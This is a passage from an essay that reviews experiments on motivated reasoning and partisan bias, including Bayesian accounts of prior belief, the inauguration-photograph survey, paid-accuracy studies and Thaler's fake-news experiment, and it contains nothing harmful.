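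Suppose two people read a report that banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Both think there is an 80% chance that the researchers are reliable and the report is right, and a 20% chance that they are careless and the report is no better than a coin toss. Before reading it, one was 90% sure that bans reduce crime, and the other thought there was only a 10% chance.

The sceptic thinks this result has a 10% chance of being true. Reliable researchers would report it only if it were true, so the chance that the researchers are reliable and report it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Careless researchers would report it half the time, so the chance that the researchers are careless and report it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Given the report, the chance that the researchers are reliable is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 44%. The same calculation for the believer gives 88%.

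| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that bans work, before reading | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the researchers are reliable, before reading | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the researchers are reliable, after reading | 88% | 44% |
| Chance that bans work, after reading | 99% | 50% |

These two readers gave the report the same likelihood ratio of 9, because it had a 90% chance of appearing if bans work and a 10% chance if they don't. They followed Kahan's rule that the weight of evidence should not depend on what the reader already believes, and the sceptic moved a long way towards the unwelcome conclusion. But an experimenter who asked them to rate the research would find their ratings 44 points apart and might wrongly call them biased.

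This weakens the reply that Ditto's team gave to Baron and Jost, which relied on the same rule. Prior beliefs can properly affect how good a study seems even when they don't affect how much it changes the reader's mind. The point is weaker when a study's description spells out the methods, because readers can then check the work instead of guessing how careful the researchers were.

Different trust in a source has a similar effect. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that bans work, but one thinks the researchers are 90% likely to be reliable and the other thinks 20%. After reading the report, the first is 95% sure that bans work and the second 60%. This time their likelihood ratios differ (19 and 1.5), even though neither wants a particular answer.

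People may come to trust different sources simply because they are exposed to different ones. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Americans who were sceptical about the disease tended to distrust the mainstream outlets that liberals trusted and to trust conservative outlets such as Fox News. The researchers suggest that the information each side received divided them. But this evidence is correlational, and people may choose a news channel because it suits their group.

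If Kahan is right that group loyalty also shapes people's prior beliefs, an analysis that holds those beliefs constant removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. It can still show whether loyalty affects how people judge the evidence, beyond its effect on their prior beliefs.

### Giving people less time to think

Bago and colleagues ran two experiments that measured prior belief and also varied how much people could think. They recruited 1,007 Americans for the first and 1,266 for the second, and asked them to rate their agreement with six arguments about climate change from 0 to 100. Each argument had one version that supported the scientific consensus and one that opposed it, and nobody saw both.

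Some participants had to hold a pattern of five dots in memory while they read, and had 28 seconds to answer, the average time that people in a pretest took just to read an argument. The others could take as long as they liked. On Kahan's theory, extra thought should push Republicans as a group towards the sceptical arguments and Democrats away from them.

Party made no detectable difference to the effect of thinking in either experiment (P = 0.77 and 0.79). The effect depended on whether people already believed that humans are changing the climate. The table shows, in points, how much agreement with the sceptical arguments rose or fell when people had time to think.

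| Participants | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All who accepted climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| All who rejected it | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who rejected it | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Thinking moved Republicans' judgments in opposite directions depending on what they believed about climate change. Bago's team could detect this because party and belief are less closely tied than people often assume. The correlation between them was 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.44 in the second, and most Republicans in both accepted that humans are changing the climate.

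Extra thought made no reliable difference to how people judged the arguments for the consensus. Bago and colleagues suspected that people already knew these arguments and had nothing left to work out. In a follow-up with 4,733 people, the arguments for the consensus were more familiar, scoring 53 out of 100 on average against 42 for the sceptical ones. Extra thought strengthened the influence of prior belief most when the arguments were unfamiliar. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that people were not defending cherished beliefs, since they would presumably defend those hardest against familiar challenges. That inference is shaky, because someone who has heard an argument many times may have a rebuttal ready and need no extra time to use it.

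The experiments have other limits as tests of motive. Participants rated how much they agreed with an argument, not how strong it was as evidence, and even someone who weighs evidence fairly will agree less with a conclusion they think is false. Only about 15% of participants rejected human-caused climate change, so the figures for them are imprecise. Party also had some influence of its own regardless of thinking time, clearly in the first experiment and marginally in the second (P = 0.051). This may reflect party loyalty, or prior beliefs that one or two questions with four possible answers did not fully measure.

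Bago's team accept that thinking may help people find excuses for what they already believe, and they do not claim to have shown that people were fair-minded. They say they prefer the explanation based on accuracy because it is simpler. Their results are strong evidence only against the idea that reasoning directly serves party loyalty, the part of Kahan's theory that also did badly in the later numeracy experiments.

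*Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a working paper on how people judge news about politicised topics, reports that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, especially when the truth went against their own position. On some topics, however, higher ability made motivated judgement worse, which the researchers think happens when the subject is complex.

### The inauguration photographs

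Prior belief cannot explain a wrong answer to a question that anyone can settle by looking. Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 raised such a question. The White House press secretary insisted that it had drawn the largest audience ever, but photographs showed a much smaller crowd than at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) reports a survey of 1,388 American adults that began two days after the ceremony and used two of these photographs.

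They asked half the sample which photograph came from which inauguration. They asked the other half only which photograph had more people in it. These are the percentages who gave the wrong answer:

| Voted for | Which photograph is whose? | Which has more people? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 41% | 15% |
| Clinton | 8% | 2% |
| Nobody | 21% | 3% |

A wrong answer to the first question could be an honest guess by someone who had not seen the pictures before and assumed that their own candidate had drawn the bigger crowd. That explanation doesn't work for the second question. If 2% or 3% of people get it wrong through carelessness, then about 12% of Trump voters gave an answer they must have known was false. Schaffner and Luks conclude that these voters were using the question to show support for Trump.

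The original researchers had not registered their plans in advance, so Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study in October 2019 with 1,018 people. More Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong photograph, although the difference was smaller. Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, reports that Republicans who identified strongly with the party were more likely to choose the wrong photograph than those who only leaned Republican. People who chose it were also more likely to agree that Obama is the Antichrist, so some extreme survey answers may be insincere too.

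The photograph study shows that some people answer insincerely, but it is a poor guide to how many do so on other subjects. Trump's press secretary had just made the size of the crowd a test of loyalty, and few survey questions are so closely tied to one man's pride. Even then, 85% of Trump voters answered correctly. The study also could not test Democrats for insincere answers, because they had no reason to claim that the smaller crowd was larger.

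### Paying for correct answers

Most disputed facts can't be checked in a photograph, so researchers test for insincerity by offering a random half of the participants money for correct answers and seeing whether the two parties' answers differ less in that half. People who were answering only to support their side should stop when it costs them money.

Payment also gives people a reason to think harder, which Kunda called an accuracy goal, and this complicates the result. Suppose a Republican says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president, but gives the correct figure when paid for a correct answer. He may have known it all along. Or he may have first answered from a general feeling that the president was doing badly, and searched his memory properly only when offered money. In the second case he believed his first answer, and the bias was in his reasoning. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*,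 a review of this research, concludes that Democrats and Republicans often give different answers without holding sincere, considered differences of belief, but that the cause of the difference is hard to determine.

Across 44 American studies that used payment, appeals for honesty or similar methods, the average gap between the parties fell from about 19% of the answer scale to about 14%. Payment alone reduced the gap by about a third, and the rest remained even when people's answers lost them money. These reductions are an upper limit on the insincerity that the methods detected, since some of the change probably came from people thinking harder.

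Another weakness of paying people for correct answers is that they can look the answers up. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes an experiment by the political scientist Matthew Graham that avoided this problem. In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,500 Americans to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published. Some could win $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 more optimistic with it, a change that could easily be chance. People who could win the bonus did try harder, spending longer on the questions and looking up more information.

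Trump's claim that fraud decided the 2020 election was another likely subject for insincere answers. To look for them, Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, encouraged people to be honest, gave them other opportunities to express similar feelings, and let them bet on predictions that followed from the claim. They also used a list experiment, in which one group says how many statements on a list they agree with and another group does the same for the list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' averages shows how many people agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual having to admit it. By all these methods, nearly everyone who said they believed the claim seemed to mean it.

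Other studies have found more insincerity. Jakesch, Koren and Evtush, in *The Role of Source, Headline and Expressive Responding in Political News Evaluation*, paired news claims at random with news outlets and paid some of their 400 participants for accuracy. They found significant evidence of insincere answers, particularly among people on the right. Whether people believed a claim depended heavily on how well it fit their politics and little on the outlet. This suggests that people did not disagree mainly because they trusted different sources, though a claim's content can also seem more or less plausible depending on what a person already believes. Graham, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, found that insincere answers made people look more partisan than they were but did not hide any greater ability to tell statements of fact from opinions.

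Insincerity therefore seems to vary a lot by subject, and nobody can yet predict where it will be common. Graham has called for experiments to isolate why people give partisan answers, according to PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research.

### A message that prior belief cannot judge

To isolate motive, a researcher needs evidence that an unbiased person would have no reason to trust or distrust, whatever they believed beforehand. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) made such evidence separately for each participant.

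Participants in the experiment first answered a factual question that had a numerical answer. One question was what the American murder rate was in 2016, given that it was 54 per million people in 2008, before Obama became president. Participants had to give their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it, and had to say how likely it was to be True News.

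Suppose a woman guesses 50 and the message says that the answer is greater. True News would send this message if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50. She thinks each case has a probability of one half. The message is equally probable from either source, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change her view of where it came from. This holds whatever she guesses, because the message always compares the answer with her own guess.

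Thaler's model of a motivated reasoner adds one term to Bayes' theorem, which here takes the form of logarithms:

log odds that the source is True News = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (appeal of the message if true − appeal of the message if false)

φ measures how much a person's wishes affect their reasoning, and is 0 for someone who follows Bayes' theorem. The likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and that term disappears. Any systematic difference between how people judge pleasing and displeasing messages must then come from the last term.

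In June 2018, 987 people from Mechanical Turk completed the experiment and passed its attention checks. The main analysis used the 897 who preferred one party to the other. They answered questions on nine political topics, including crime, climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, and rated messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics taken separately, and larger among people with stronger party preferences.

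Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted messages on these topics about 4 points less than political messages that pleased them and about 5 points more than those that displeased them, so the bias worked in both directions. A replication a year later, with new participants and hypotheses registered in advance, confirmed the main results.

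The effect is moderate. The average ratings for the two kinds of message were about 53% and 62%, if they lay equally far on either side of the overall average of 57%. Moving from 53% to 62% takes quite weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. But people see political news every day, and small shifts in the same direction could add up. The messages also changed people's beliefs about the facts, although they contained nothing an unbiased person could learn from. Participants who guessed a second time were more likely to change their answers in the direction that favoured their party.

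The second guesses also help to rule out insincerity. Someone who wanted to show support for their party would already have slanted the first guess, and would have no reason to move further in the same direction after an uninformative message. Participants earned points for accuracy that raised their chance of a $10 bonus, so slanted answers made the bonus less likely.

Another possible explanation is that people guessed quickly at first and thought about the question properly only when they saw the message. If more thought brought to mind facts that favoured their party, their first guess was not their true median and the message was informative after all. Thaler found no sign that people spent longer on pleasing messages than on displeasing ones, which makes this less likely but does not exclude it. The sample also had more than twice as many Democratic supporters as Republican ones.

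Thaler's result is the best evidence that motive affects political judgement when prior belief gives no reason to lean either way, but it is much weaker evidence for identity protection. Participants were also too ready to believe messages that they had done better than other people in the experiment, and nobody's group membership depended on that. In Thaler's model, people distort evidence because they find some conclusions attractive, whereas Kahan thinks the distortion serves a purpose, such as keeping friends. The experiment cannot distinguish the two accounts.

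### Whether selective checking is motivated reasoning

Philosophers have raised a different doubt about motive, which applies even if we accept the results of Kahan's numeracy experiment. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre go through Kahan's explanation step by step and ask at which step people give the evidence the wrong weight.

On that explanation, a numerate reader works through the numbers in the gun-ban table when a quick glance suggests an unwelcome answer. She then reasons as she would about a skin cream and gives the evidence the weight it deserves. Her politics prompted the calculation without distorting it, so Glüer-Pagin and Spectre see motivation to reason here but no motivated reasoning.

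Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also point out that Kahan does not fully explain why a numerate person accepts a welcome first impression without checking it. Numerate people usually check tables even when nothing threatens them, as they did with the skin cream, so the absence of a threat alone cannot explain why they don't check a welcome result. They may fear what they would find. But then they are avoiding information, as a person might avoid a newspaper, and have not done the reasoning that could be distorted.

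The philosophers conclude that even a reliable skill effect would not support identity protection over its rivals. They claim only that Kahan's mechanism could explain the results, not that it does. That is enough for their argument, because an effect that can arise without motivated reasoning is not evidence for it. They also suggest that numerate people may know more about politics and so have better grounds for doubting a surprising result.

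It is unclear whether Kahan has replied, but there are two ways to defend him. One is that the dispute is about a word. A person who checks only unwelcome results is pursuing what Kunda called a directional goal. Every step she takes may be sound, but her conclusions will be wrong more often in one direction. The other comes from a debate that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre themselves describe, in which some philosophers hold that a belief can be unjustified because of evidence the believer should have collected. On that view, a numerate reader who could have found the right answer in a minute but did not try has made a mistake in reasoning as well as in effort.

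The definition matters in practice because clearer evidence will help people who stop reasoning too soon, but not people who misjudge evidence they have understood. Gustafsson and colleagues found that printing the percentages almost removed the gap among authoritarian participants, which supports the explanation that people stop too soon. Baker and colleagues found that the bias persisted even on easy problems, which supports the explanation that people misjudge evidence they have understood.

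### Which cause fits film, numbers and written claims

When people judge numerical evidence, the findings fit motive best, if motive includes selective checking. In the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, allowing for prior beliefs barely reduced the advantage of congruent answers, and in principle a prior belief should not stop someone from reporting what a table shows. A belief can still affect which results people check, since it is reasonable to go over a sum again when the answer looks odd. Insincerity is a poor explanation for most of the gap. People who were answering only to support their side would have kept giving its answer after Gustafsson and colleagues printed the percentages, as some Trump voters did with the photographs. The exception is COVID-19, where prior belief mattered more than party.

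For written claims, there is some evidence for motive, prior belief and insincere answers. In Thaler's experiment, motive had a moderate effect on whether people trusted a message. Bago and colleagues show that people judge arguments largely by what they already believe, and the payment studies suggest that insincerity explains less than half of the gap in ordinary surveys. None of these studies used descriptions of protests or crimes. Readers who rated protesters they disliked as more violent may have filled in missing details with what they expected such people to do. An experiment that measured those expectations first would help settle whether they did.

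The evidence for motive is weakest in studies that use film, although film made the idea famous. Prior belief could explain most of the results, including the gap over the car chase, the false memories of violence at the Women's March and the shifts of similar size among Republicans and Independents after they watched the shooting of Renee Good. Only the experiment with Blue and Green groups rules out prior belief, and it found a bias in only some of the viewers. The film studies also don't show how many viewers reported what they had really seen. Researchers could find out simply by paying viewers for correct answers about who touched whom or how many people were standing in a doorway.
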